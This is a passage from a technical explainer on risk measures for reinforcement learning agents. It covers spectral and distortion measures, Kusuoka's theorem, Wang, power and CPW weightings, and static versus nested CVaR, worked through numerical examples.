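Here μ is the share of the total weight that each level α receives. A spectral measure is therefore a weighted average of CVaRs, including the ordinary average, which is CVaR at α = 1.

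Suppose a designer gives weight 0.8 to the average and 0.2 to CVaR at 0.01. Moghimi and Ku list this form, called mean-CVaR, among the common spectra. Here φ is 20.8 over the worst hundredth of ranks and 0.8 everywhere else, so each of the worst 10 episodes in 1,000 counts 26 times as much as each of the other 990. Policy A always returns 60, and policy B returns 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise.

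| Objective | A | B | C | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 90 | 103.9 | C |
| CVaR at 0.01 | 60 | 0 | −500 | A |
| 0.8 × average + 0.2 × CVaR at 0.01 | 60 | 72 | −16.9 | B |

The agent chooses B under the mixture, but not under either component alone or under CVaR at any single level. The distortion function g shows why. B is worth 100 − 100 g(0.1) and C is worth 110 − 610 g(0.01), so the agent's choice depends only on g(0.1) and g(0.01). B beats A if g(0.1) is below 0.4, and it beats C if 610 g(0.01) is greater than 10 + 100 g(0.1).

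In CVaR, α determines both g(0.01) and g(0.1). For any α of 0.1 or more, g(0.1) is exactly ten times g(0.01), so 610 g(0.01) equals 61 g(0.1), which is always less than 10 + 100 g(0.1). For a smaller α, g(0.1) is 1 and B is worth nothing. The mixture has g(0.01) = 0.208 and g(0.1) = 0.28, so it weights a one-in-a-hundred disaster at about 21 times its probability and a one-in-ten disappointment at only 2.8 times.

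A designer who tunes only α sees the agent take C above 0.122 and A below it. The shape of the weights prevents the agent from picking B at any α, however finely tuned, so the designer could wrongly conclude that the task offers only reckless and timid behaviour. With the mixture, the agent picks B whenever the weight on CVaR at 0.01 is between about 2.7% and 33%, so the designer doesn't need to set that weight precisely.

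The mixture also fixes some of CVaR's other faults. If B's good outcome rises from 100 to 1,000, B's value under the mixture rises from 72 to 720, whereas its CVaR at 0.1 stays at 0. The variant of C that returns −12 in 5% of episodes is worth 80.7 under the mixture, far more than C, even though the two have the same average. In the warehouse, the pair of independent robots is worth about 87 and the pair with the shared bug about −34.

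The mixture still can't separate some policies, because its spectrum is flat within the worst hundredth. A policy that returns −60,890 once in 10,000 episodes and 110 otherwise has the same average as C and the same CVaR at 0.01, so the mixture values both policies at −16.9. To separate them, a spectrum has to fall somewhere within the worst hundredth. CVaR at 0.005 has such a spectrum, and it values C at −500 and the other policy at −1,110.

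The freedom to choose φ also requires more justification. Acerbi says that an investor who cares about differences outside the worst α of cases may not be satisfied with any single α, and needs some weight on every rank. But he says that financial arguments alone give no reason to prefer a particular φ. Within the three conditions, the choice depends on the investor's own attitude to risk.

### Kusuoka's theorem

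Not every coherent measure is a mixture of CVaRs, even among those that depend only on the distribution of returns. Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, found the general form. A measure is coherent and law-invariant exactly when there is a set ℳ of mixtures for which

V(Z) = min ∫ CVaR_α(Z) μ(dα), taken over all μ in ℳ

A mild continuity condition, the Fatou property, must also hold. The formula resembles the risk envelope, except that the agent takes the lowest value over a set of attitudes to risk instead of the lowest average over a set of probability distributions. If the measure is also comonotone additive, Kusuoka shows that a single mixture is enough and that it is unique, so two designers who choose different mixtures will disagree about the value of at least one return.

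A set can have more than one mixture because designers disagree. For example, one designer might favour the mixture above and another CVaR at 0.2, and they might agree to use whichever value is lower.

| Objective | A | B | C | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × average + 0.2 × CVaR at 0.01 | 60 | 72 | −16.9 | B |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 60 | 50 | 79.5 | C |
| Lower of the two | 60 | 50 | −16.9 | A |

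The compromise is coherent and law-invariant, but it selects a policy that neither designer's measure would. It also isn't comonotone additive. Suppose one robot runs B and another runs C, and the second fails only when the first does. Under the lower-of-two rule, their combined return is worth about 55.1, but the separate values of B and C add up to only 33.1. The pair gains 22 without any hedging because the combined valuation must apply one mixture to both robots, while the separate valuations used a different one for each.

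Kusuoka also proves that if a law-invariant coherent measure never assigns a return a value above its VaR at level α, it never assigns one above its CVaR at that level either. A designer who wants a coherent, law-invariant measure at least as cautious as VaR must therefore accept one at least as cautious as CVaR, which is a reason to replace VaR with CVaR in particular.

The theorem assumes that the underlying probability space has no atoms, so any event can be split into less likely ones. *Kusuoka representations of coherent risk measures in general probability spaces* (2015) states that the representation can fail without this assumption, for example when there are finitely many outcomes. Suppose there are only two outcomes, failure with probability 0.01 and success with probability 0.99, and let V(Z) be the return in the event of success. This rule is coherent and comonotone additive.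 It is also law-invariant, because no two different returns have the same distribution when these are the only outcomes. Yet it values policy C at 110, above C's average return of 103.9, and no mixture of CVaRs can value a policy above its average return.

Majumdar and Pavone state the single-mixture theorem for a finite set of outcomes without this caveat, so this rule is a counterexample to their version. Defining the measure on all distributions of returns fixes the problem, and a designer would do this for an agent that has to compare many policies.

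### Which class contains which

Coherent measures and distortion measures are overlapping classes, and neither contains the other. Spectral measures are the overlap.

| Class | What defines it | A member outside the next class down |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | The four axioms | The worse of C's average returns under two models of its failures |
| Coherent and law-invariant | Lowest value over a set of CVaR mixtures | The lower of the two designers' values |
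| Spectral | One CVaR mixture, or a concave g | 0.8 × average + 0.2 × CVaR at 0.01 |
| CVaR | One level α | |

Every spectral measure is also a distortion measure, but some distortion measures, such as VaR, aren't spectral. Subadditivity is the only one of Majumdar and Pavone's six axioms that a distortion measure can fail. The entropic measure belongs to none of the classes in the table, and *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* gives it as an example of a convex measure that isn't a distortion measure.

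Terminology varies between fields. Majumdar and Pavone use "distortion risk metric" only for measures that satisfy all six axioms, and treat the term as equivalent to "spectral", so they don't count VaR as a distortion measure. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the wider meaning and add "coherent" when they need a concave g. The difference matters when someone follows Majumdar and Pavone's recommendation of distortion measures but uses a software library that accepts any g, including non-concave ones.

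### Bending probabilities instead of outcomes

Economists developed distortion measures before finance researchers did, while looking for an alternative to expected utility. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a decision-maker applies a utility function to each outcome and averages the results using the true probabilities. Risk aversion comes from the curve of that function, which makes each extra unit of return add less utility than the one before. The entropic measure works this way, with an exponential utility function.

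Expected utility rests on the independence axiom. If you prefer X to Y, you must also prefer X to Y when each is replaced by a lottery that gives it with the same probability and gives W otherwise. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, replaced this with an axiom about mixing returns. If you prefer X to Y, you must still prefer X after averaging each with W rank by rank, from the worst return with the worst to the best with the best.

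EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, a university handbook page, lists the other axioms. Preferences depend only on distributions, rank every pair of options, change continuously and respect dominance (an option with at least as high a chance of exceeding every threshold is at least as good). Together with Yaari's axiom, they hold exactly when the decision-maker ranks returns between 0 and 1 by

V(Z) = ∫₀¹ f(P(Z > t)) dt

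for some continuous f that never falls. This is a distortion measure with g(u) = 1 − f(1 − u), since f bends the probability of doing better than t and g bends the probability of doing no better. Returns enter the formula unbent. VaR is excluded because its g isn't continuous.

Each theory violates the other's axiom. Under the mixture of the average and CVaR at 0.01, a guaranteed 75 is better than B, which is worth 72. If the agent instead gets its chosen option only half the time and 0 otherwise, choosing the 75 is worth 30 and choosing B is worth 36. The preference reverses, which the independence axiom forbids. Many people reverse their choices in the same way when a guaranteed option becomes uncertain, and one of Yaari's aims was to explain such "paradoxes" of expected utility.

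The entropic agent violates Yaari's axiom instead. It switched from B to C when all returns were divided by ten, which is the same as averaging each return with a guaranteed 0, with nine-tenths of the weight on the 0.

Distortion measures reweight probabilities but leave returns unchanged, which causes a problem when an agent can divide its stake. Because A is certain, any distortion measure values a split between A and C at the weighted average of their two values. The best split is therefore all A or all C, except at an exact tie. With CVaR, the agent moves its entire stake from A to C when α crosses 0.122. By contrast, the entropic agent with β = −0.01 would put about 36% of its stake in C and the rest in A. A designer who wants an agent to take a moderate share of a risky opportunity will struggle to get that from a distortion measure alone.

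John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility (1982) bends both outcomes and probabilities:

V(Z) = ∫₀¹ U(F⁻¹(u)) dg(u)

where U is a utility function. If g(u) = u, this is expected utility. If U is a straight line, it is Yaari's theory, which *Dual Betweenness* describes as a special version of the rank-dependent model.

Earlier theories distorted the probability of each outcome separately, which can produce absurd results. If a decision-maker treats every 1% chance as if it were 5%, a return spread evenly over 100 values just below 60 has a total weight of 5 and is worth almost 300, far more than a guaranteed 60. Ranking the outcomes and distorting their cumulative probability avoids this, because the weights always add up to g(1) = 1.

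Combining a curved utility with a distortion function makes the agent more cautious than either does alone. B is worth 84.1 with only the exponential utility, at β = −0.01, and 72 with only the mixture's distortion function. With both, converted back into units of return, it is worth about 60.7, barely more than A. This extra caution can also arise by accident, when one engineer enlarges the penalties for bad outcomes in the reward and another then applies a risk measure to the result. Each adjustment may be reasonable alone, but together they can make the agent more cautious than either engineer intended.

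## How do CVaR, Wang, power and CPW weightings differ?

A designer who uses a distortion measure must also choose its distortion function g. Research on risk-sensitive agents mostly uses the seven families below, each shown with its spectrum φ. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is at most x, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into the corresponding x.

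| Family | g(u) | φ(u) | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | u/α, up to a maximum of 1 | 1/α up to rank α, then 0 | 0 < α ≤ 1 |
| Mean-CVaR | (1 − w)u + w × CVaR's g | 1 − w, plus w/α up to rank α | 0 ≤ w ≤ 1, and α as above |
| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + λ) | exp(−λΦ⁻¹(u) − λ²/2) | λ ≥ 0 |
| Proportional hazard | u^(1/r) | (1/r) u^(1/r − 1) | r ≥ 1 |
| Dual power | 1 − (1 − u)^r | r(1 − u)^(r − 1) | r ≥ 1 |
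| Exponential | (1 − e^(−ru)) / (1 − e^(−r)) | re^(−ru) / (1 − e^(−r)) | r > 0 |
| CPW | u^η / (u^η + (1 − u)^η)^(1/η) | High at both ends, low in between | η below 1, usually 0.71 |

The first six functions are concave over the ranges shown, so those measures are coherent. Each becomes the plain average at one end of its range: α = 1 for CVaR, w = 0 for mean-CVaR, λ = 0 for Wang, r = 1 for the two power families and r close to 0 for the exponential. CPW is not coherent because its g is concave at low ranks and convex at high ones, as Vijayan and Prashanth (2021) point out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*.

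Moghimi and Ku list the spectra of the first six families, but their Wang spectrum has the opposite sign in front of Φ⁻¹(u), so it falls from the worst rank to the best only if their parameter is negative.

Several of these families come from insurance, where the reweighted average is used as the price of taking on a risk. *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* (2015) credits Denneberg with introducing distortion measures for this purpose in 1994, and Wang with developing them. *Distortion risk measures for sums of dependent losses* (2011) attributes the proportional hazard measure and the Wang measure to Wang, the latter under the name "normal transform". CVaR comes from finance and CPW from psychology.

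CVaR is the only one of the seven that ignores part of the distribution. Wang (2001), in *A Risk Measure That Goes Beyond Coherence*, argued that both VaR and CVaR (which he calls Tail-VaR) discard useful information in a large part of the loss distribution and so provide no incentive for risk management. He proposed a coherent measure that uses the whole distribution. Raising policy B's good outcome from 100 to 1,000 does not change its CVaR at 0.1, but it raises its Wang value at λ = 1 from about 61 to 611.

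*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) tests its method with both CVaR and the Wang measure. It uses CVaR because it is common and easy to interpret, and Wang because it takes the entire distribution into account.

### Wang on the three policies

The Wang formula converts a cumulative probability into a position on the bell curve, moves that position λ to the right, and converts it back. Policy C yields 110 with probability 0.99 and −500 otherwise, so its failure occupies the worst 1% of outcomes. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to position −2.326, which λ = 1 moves to −1.326, or a probability of 0.092. The formula therefore weights the failure as if it happened 9.2% of the time, and C is worth 110 − 610 × 0.092, or about 53.7.

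Policy B yields 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The Wang transform shifts the failure probability's normal quantile from −1.282 to −0.282, which raises the weight on failure from 0.1 to 0.389. B is then worth 61.1 and Policy A is still worth 60, so the agent picks B.

No level of CVaR produces that choice, and mean-CVaR needs a second parameter to get it. With Wang, varying λ alone can produce any of the three policies. The agent picks C when λ is below about 0.86, B between 0.86 and 1.03, and A above that. The range for B is fairly narrow, though, and λ = 1 is close to its upper end. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) notes that for very large λ, almost all of the probability moves to the worst outcomes.

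### Capped and uncapped weights

The two power families treat rare disasters very differently, though they look similar. When r is a whole number, dual power gives the average result of the worst of r independent episodes. With r = 2, B is worth 81, because both episodes succeed with probability 0.81. Proportional hazard is named after the hazard rate, which measures how quickly the chance of a still larger loss falls as losses grow. Raising every such chance to the power 1/r divides the hazard rate by r, which stretches the tail.

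To compare the families fairly, we can set each one so that it gives B a value of 61.1, as Wang does at λ = 1. They then all give the same weight to a one-in-ten bad outcome, and any remaining differences are in how they weight rarer events. The last column shows the policy that has the same average as C but returns −60,890 once in 10,000 episodes and 110 otherwise.

| Measure | Weight on a 1% failure | B | C | Agent picks | One disaster in 10,000 |
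|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.257 | 3.9% | 61.1 | 86.3 | C | 86.3 |
| Dual power, r = 4.68 | 4.6% | 61.1 | 82.0 | C | 81.5 |
| Exponential, r = 4.88 | 4.8% | 61.1 | 80.7 | C | 80.0 |
| Wang, λ = 1 | 9.2% | 61.1 | 53.7 | B | −90 |
| Proportional hazard, r = 2.44 | 15.1% | 61.1 | 17.6 | B | −1,289 |
| Mean-CVaR, 32% on CVaR at 0.01 | 32.8% | 61.1 | −90 | B | −90 |

Dual power and exponential weightings behave much like CVaR. Their spectra are smooth, while CVaR's has a jump, but all three limit an event's weight to a fixed multiple of its probability, however rare the event is. In the table, that multiple is between 3.9 and 4.9. Raising the limit enough for C's failure to affect the choice would raise the weight on B's failure almost as much, so a dual power or exponential agent never picks B, whatever r is.

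The Wang and proportional hazard spectra grow without limit near rank 0, so the rarer a disaster is, the more they multiply its probability. At these settings, the weight on a one-in-10,000 event is about 33 times its probability under Wang and 229 times under proportional hazard. Vijayan and Prashanth prefer smooth distortion functions to CVaR's. Smoothness does give every rank some weight, but the table suggests that a designer who mainly fears very rare disasters should first check whether the spectrum has a cap.

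With an uncapped spectrum, one unlucky episode can greatly change the agent's estimate of its value. If the estimate uses 1,000 episodes, the worst one gets 0.4% of the weight under CVaR, 1.8% under Wang and 5.9% under proportional hazard. For some heavy-tailed losses, an uncapped measure is infinite even though the average loss is finite. This happens with proportional hazard at r = 2 when the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to x^(−1.5). Moghimi and Ku's training method relies on a formula that holds only for bounded spectra, so it can't be used with Wang or proportional hazard unless the designer caps their spectra.

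### Normally distributed returns

All these differences vanish when returns follow a normal distribution. If Z has average m and standard deviation s, its return at rank u is m + sΦ⁻¹(u). Putting this into the definition of a distortion measure gives

V(Z) = ∫₀¹ (m + sΦ⁻¹(u)) dg(u) = m − ks, where k = −∫₀¹ Φ⁻¹(u) dg(u)

The first term is m because the weights add up to 1. The constant k depends only on g, so for normal returns every distortion measure with a finite k is the average minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The choice of family and parameter then affects the measure only through the value of k.

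For Wang, k is λ, because the reweighting shifts the bell curve λ standard deviations to the left without changing its shape. For CVaR, k is the height of the standard bell curve at its α-quantile, divided by α. At α = 0.1 that is 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755, so CVaR at 0.1 and Wang at λ = 1.755 give the same value for every normally distributed return. For a return with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, that value is 100 − 1.755 × 20 = 64.9. VaR at about 0.04 has the same k and so also gives 64.9.

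CVaR at 0.1 values policy C at 49, Wang at λ = 1.755 values it at about −63, and VaR at 0.04 values it at 110. For policy B, Wang gives the higher value, about 32 compared with 0 under CVaR. The choice of measure can also change which policy the agent picks, even at milder settings. Wang at λ = 1 matches CVaR at α = 0.381 on normal returns, yet the Wang agent picks B and the CVaR agent picks C, which it values at 94.

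*Robust distortion risk metrics with Wasserstein and Unimodal Constraints* (2025) works with elliptical distributions, a class that includes the normal and the heavier-tailed Student's t. For these distributions, the risk term is still a constant times the standard deviation, but the constant depends on the shape of the distribution as well as on g. CVaR at 0.1 and Wang at 1.755 have the same constant for normal returns but generally different ones for Student's t, so a designer who matches two measures for one shape has to match them again for another.

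The choice of family matters most when returns are far from normal, such as when a single rare crash outweighs everything else in the episode. A return that adds up many small, roughly independent rewards is often close to normal, and on such a task a well-matched CVaR agent and Wang agent rank the available policies in nearly the same way. A designer who compares families only on tasks like this could wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't matter much.

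### CPW describes people

CPW comes from cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. According to *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the curve typically captures people's tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of more certain ones. With η = 0.71, g(0.01) is 0.036, so a 1% chance of disaster is weighted as 3.6%. C is then worth 87.8 and B 83.4, and the agent picks C.

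That paper allows any η between 0 and 1, but the formula isn't a distortion function for every η in that range. At η = 0.2 it gives g(0.01) = 0.075 and g(0.5) = 0.054, and a cumulative weight can't fall as more ranks are added. The paper also gives an alternative by Prelec, exp(−(−ln p)^η), which has a similar shape but a different scale. At the same η of 0.71, it raises the weight of a 1% event to 5.2%.

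Prospect theory itself contains more than this one curve. It measures every outcome from a reference point, applies one utility function to gains and another to losses, and reweights the two sides separately. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) gives the full value as

V(Z) = ∫₀^∞ w⁺(P(u⁺(Z) > z)) dz − ∫₀^∞ w⁻(P(u⁻(Z) > z)) dz

where u⁺ and u⁻ are the utilities of gains and losses and w⁺ and w⁻ are the two weighting curves. The formula counts probability from the best outcome for gains and from the worst outcome for losses.

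An agent that uses CPW as its g counts from the worst outcome for gains as well as losses, so its values can differ from those of full prospect theory. With a reference point of 0, linear utilities and the 0.71 curve for both gains and losses, prospect theory treats all of B's outcomes as gains or zero. It values B at 100 × w(0.9), or 78.8, while the single curve gives 83.4. The two values agree only if the reference point is at least 100, which makes all of B's outcomes losses or zero. A CPW agent thus follows a simplified prospect theory that treats every return as a loss relative to some better return.

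Whether an agent should imitate people in this way depends on its purpose. A simulated pedestrian, or a model of how customers respond to a price, should reproduce human choices, including the odd ones. CPW may also suit an agent that chooses on someone's behalf, if that person wants it to choose as they would. The main question then is why people overweight rare events. If they misjudge the probabilities, an agent with better estimates has no reason to copy the mistake. But if they know the probabilities and still care more about extremes, the curve reflects a preference that a designer might want to respect.

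Even in the second case, CPW is a poor choice for a designer who cares only about disasters, because it also overweights rare successes. A lottery ticket that pays 5,000 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise has an average payoff of 50. CPW gives the best 1% of ranks 4.9% of the weight, so the agent values the ticket at 244 and prefers it to a certain 60 and to both B and C. No spectral measure can value the ticket above its average. A mean-CVaR measure with 2.7% of its weight on CVaR at 0.01 gives a 1% disaster the same 3.6% weight as CPW does, but values the ticket at 48.7.

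The excess weight on successes also affects normal returns. CPW's constant k is about −0.12, so the value it gives a normal return is the average *plus* about 0.12 standard deviations. Given two normal returns with the same average, the agent prefers the more variable one.

### The same curve used backwards

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, brought CPW, Wang, a power formula and CVaR into deep reinforcement learning together, and later papers often copy their list. An implicit quantile network is a neural network that takes a rank τ and outputs the estimated return at that rank. To value an action, the agent draws ranks at random between 0 and 1 and averages the network's outputs. To make the agent sensitive to risk, Dabney and colleagues first pass each drawn rank through a function β:

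V(Z) = E[F⁻¹(β(τ))], with τ drawn evenly from 0 to 1

For CVaR, β(τ) = ητ, where η is the risk level α. At 0.1, this squeezes all the draws into the worst tenth.

The weight on C's failure follows directly. The agent sees −500 whenever β(τ) is 0.01 or less. Since β is a rising function, this happens when τ is at most β⁻¹(0.01), and the probability of drawing such a τ is β⁻¹(0.01). The same argument works at any rank, so the distortion function is the inverse of β:

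g(u) = β⁻¹(u)

For CVaR at 0.1, β⁻¹(0.01) is 0.1, and C is worth 49, as it should be. For CPW, Dabney and colleagues set β to the formula in the first table, with η = 0.71. That formula reaches 0.01 at τ ≈ 0.0016, so the 1% disaster is weighted as if its probability were about 0.16%. The paper doesn't report this figure. It and the figures in the table below are calculated here from the paper's formulas.

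| | Worst 1% counts as | Best 1% counts as | C | Lottery ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1% | 1% | 103.9 | 50 |
| CPW as g | 3.6% | 4.9% | 87.8 | 244 |
| CPW on the sampled rank | 0.16% | 0.10% | 109.1 | 5 |

Applied to the sampled rank, the CPW curve describes someone who neglects rare extremes, unlike the people whose choices it was fitted to, who overweight them. Dabney and colleagues noted that CPW(.71) and another of their distributions "reduce the impact of the tails". On normally distributed returns, the constant k is about 0.09, which makes the agent very slightly risk-averse. This fits their finding that CPW agents performed almost identically to average-maximising ones on Atari games. But the agent values a return like C's above its average, because it gives the disaster very little weight.

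The mix-up is easy to make because the paper, just after defining the value by sampling, restates it as ∫F⁻¹(τ)dβ(τ), which would make β itself the distortion function. The two expressions agree for every return only when β leaves ranks unchanged. The CVaR formula shows that the sampling definition is the intended one, because under the second expression β(τ) = 0.1τ would give a tenth of the plain average, and C would be worth 10.39. The paper also describes CPW as locally concave for small τ and adds that concavity corresponds to risk aversion. That is true of g, but for a function applied to sampled ranks, convexity corresponds to risk aversion, as in the paper's risk-averse Wang setting, where β is convex.

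The inverse also changes the other families, but less harmfully. Dabney and colleagues' Wang formula is risk-averse for negative η, and their η = −1 corresponds to λ = 1 here. Their power formula for risk-averse agents is 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1+|η|)). Its inverse is 1 − (1 − u)^(1+|η|), so the formula gives the dual power measure with r = 1 + |η|, whose weights are capped.

### Later definitions

Later papers don't agree on the direction. In *RiskQ*, a method for training teams of agents, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023) apply the CPW formula directly as g, also with 0.71, which they say matches human preferences. Their agents would value C at 87.8. *Noise Distribution Decomposition based Multi-Agent Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also on teams of agents, follows Dabney and colleagues and remaps the ranks, which gives 109.1. The two weightings differ despite sharing the name CPW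 and the same parameter, so you can infer little about one from results with the other. The papers also use opposite signs for Wang, with a positive parameter making agents risk-averse in *RiskQ* and a negative one doing so in the other paper.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, have the clearest notation. They write each of Dabney and colleagues' functions as h⁻¹, the inverse of a distortion function h, which confirms the derivation above. However, their entry for CPW mistakenly repeats the Wang formula, so anyone who implemented it would build a Wang agent, which is risk-seeking at η = 0.71.

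Coherent families can also be applied in the wrong direction. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, correctly tells readers to sample from the worst fraction α to get CVaR. But the survey's general formula weights the return at rank τ by h′(1 − τ), which averages the *best* fraction α when used with the h given for CVaR. Vijayan and Prashanth apply g to the probability that the reward exceeds each amount, then maximise the result. They recommend concave functions because these make the measure coherent, which is true for losses, but a concave g applied to rewards in this way favours the best outcomes. For example, their dual power function at r = 2 gives the average reward of the better of two episodes, which is 109.9 for C.

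A designer can catch most of these errors before training by running the code on a return with a known answer. Any measure meant to be risk-averse should value C at no more than 103.9. CPW should give 87.8 if the aim is to reproduce the human tendency to overweight rare events. A result of 109.1 means the code applies the curve to the sampled rank.

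## What does a fixed risk level mean when an agent acts many times?

So far, the "worst tenth of outcomes" has meant the worst tenth of whole episodes run by one agent. A designer could also apply the level α = 0.1 to each step within an episode, or to the pooled results of a fleet of agents. These choices can produce very different behaviour, even with the same measure and α.

Suppose an episode has 100 independent steps, and at each one the agent has a 1% chance of losing 1. The average loss per episode is 1. About 7.9% of episodes lose 3 or more, and the worst tenth consists of these and some that lose exactly 2. The average loss in the worst tenth is about 3.0, so the episode's CVaR at 0.1 is −3.0. This is a static measure, meaning the agent applies it once, to the return of the whole episode.

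With a nested measure (many papers say "dynamic"), the agent applies the measure again at every step. It starts from the last step and works backwards, each time reducing everything that could happen later to one number:

V_t = CVaR_α(r_t + V_{t+1}), given the state at step t

Here r_t is the reward from step t. In the example, the worst tenth of outcomes at each step contains the entire 1% chance of a loss, so each step is worth −0.01/0.1 = −0.1. The steps are independent, so their values add up to −10. Only about one episode in 13 million loses 10 or more. A static CVaR agent would need an α of about one in 12 million to value the episode at −10.

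The gap comes from the risk envelope, the set of distributions over which a measure takes the worst-case expected loss. In the envelope of static CVaR at level 0.1, any complete sequence of events can be up to ten times as likely as the agent's model predicts. Nested CVaR allows a factor of ten at every step, so a sequence with two losses can be up to a hundred times as likely. In *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) call combining separate distributions for separate states "pasting", and show that static CVaR's envelope doesn't contain all the pasted distributions.

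Multiplying the probability of bad outcomes by ten at every step can make an agent extremely timid. At α = 0.1, a nested agent treats any one-in-ten misfortune as certain, so it also treats five in a row as certain, although the chance of that is one in 100,000. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a small decision problem in which a nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

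The nested value also depends on how often the agent applies the measure. The table shows this for the same 100 steps.

| CVaR at 0.1 applied | Value of the episode |
|---|---|
| Once, to the whole episode | −3.0 |
| Every 50 steps | −4.1 |
| Every 20 steps | −5.9 |
| Every 10 steps | −10 |
| Every step | −10 |

Here the value stops falling at −10, because by then each block's worst tenth already includes every loss. With normally distributed rewards, the value keeps falling as the number of steps grows. The earlier return, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, had a static CVaR of 64.9 at level 0.1. If that return accumulates over 100 equal, independent steps, its nested CVaR at the same level is about −251, and over 400 steps it is about −602. Making a robot's control loop four times as fast would therefore double the penalty for risk without changing the task.

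Choosing a milder level for the nested measure doesn't solve this in general, because the right level differs from problem to problem. To match static CVaR at 0.1, nested CVaR needs a level of 0.33 on the rare losses, where both give −3.0, and about 0.91 on the normal return over 100 steps.

Static measures have a similar problem because their result depends on the length of an episode. Over 1,000 of these steps, the agent loses 10 on average and about 15.8 in the worst tenth of cases. If the designer divides the same work into ten episodes and values each separately, the worst-tenth losses add up to 30.2. For an agent that runs continuously, the designer has to decide whether α applies to a day's losses or a year's.

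### Time consistency

The usual argument for nested measures is time consistency. Majumdar and Pavone define this to mean that if one situation is less risky than another in every state the agent could be in at the next step, it must also be less risky now. Static CVaR doesn't satisfy this. Their example is a scenario tree in which the agent has only one plan. With CVaR at level 2/3, the plan is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in both states the agent could reach next.

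Pflug, in *Part III*, a set of lecture slides on time consistency, gives a tree with the same pattern and level. The agent first reaches one of two states with equal probability, and then receives one of three equally likely returns:

- In the first state, the returns are 20, 10 and −10.
- In the second state, they are 2, 1 and −1.

The worst two-thirds of returns in the first state are −10 and 10, which average 0. In the second state they are −1 and 1, which also average 0. At the start, six returns are equally likely, and the worst two-thirds are −10, −1, 1 and 2, which average −2. If the agent requires this average to be at least 0, it rejects the plan at the start, even though it would accept the plan in either of the next states.

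Majumdar and Pavone call this behaviour irrational, but the two assessments average different outcomes. The 10 that offsets the −10 in the first state isn't among the worst two-thirds of outcomes for the whole plan. Pflug's slides also show that CVaR is inconsistent in only one direction, since a plan that is unacceptable in every later state is also unacceptable at the start.

In this tree, nested CVaR is less cautious than static CVaR, contrary to the common view that nested measures are always more cautious. Both later states are worth 0, so nested CVaR values the plan at 0, while static CVaR values it at −2.

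A variance limit can lead an agent to raise its own cost deliberately. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) consider an agent whose first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If it then incurs a further cost of 10 in either case, its total cost is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. Under a variance limit below 25, the agent instead chooses a further cost of 20 after a first step that costs 0, so that the total is always 20. This never improves static CVaR, because CVaR is monotone.

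### The level shifts during an episode

In an example from Gagne and Dayan, an agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a state called B. At B it can take a certain 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. At the start, CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.7 for a plan to gamble at B and 0 for a plan to take the certain 0, so the agent plans to gamble. If it reaches B and applies CVaR at level 0.1 again, the gamble's value is −2, which is worse than the certain 0, so the agent abandons its plan.

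An agent that keeps to the plan behaves at B as if α were 1. It had a 10% chance of reaching B, and every outcome there is worse than the 2 available elsewhere, so the outcomes at B make up the entire worst tenth. Only their average matters, and the gamble's average is 0.7.

Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, show how to break a static measure into later assessments that agree with the original one. For CVaR, the level in any later state is the probability, seen from that state, that the episode will finish in the original worst fraction α. Writing that level as α_t,

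CVaR_α(Z) = E[(α_t/α) × CVaR_{α_t}(Z, given what has happened so far)]

In Pflug's tree, the plan's worst two-thirds includes one of the three returns in the first state and all three in the second. The levels are therefore 1/3 and 1, and the values at those levels are −10 and 2/3. The weights α_t/α are 0.5 and 1.5, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1.5 × 2/3 = −2, as before.

In the 100-step example, the level halfway through depends on how many losses the agent has had.

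| Losses in the first 50 steps | Probability | Level for the remaining steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 0.022 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.46 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 1 |

These levels average 0.1 when weighted by their probabilities. An agent that has lost nothing becomes much more cautious, because it can still stay out of the worst tenth. One that has lost 3 is already certain to finish there, so it maximises its average outcome and accepts any small gamble that improves that average. A designer who chose α = 0.1 to prevent accidents may be surprised that the agent stops being risk-averse once several have happened.

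Moghimi and Ku (2025) traced these changes in a simulated trading task in *Beyond CVaR*. Their agent optimised CVaR at level 0.5. Over one episode, the level went from 0.5 to 0.168, then 0.355 and 0.083, later climbed to 0.819, and ended at 0, when the total return was safely above the original median.

The level depends on the agent's prospects as well as its past luck. When the agent's running total was at its lowest, the level was only 0.083 because the agent's prospects were good. It held a large stock of the asset, and selling brought in more than 2 at the next step.

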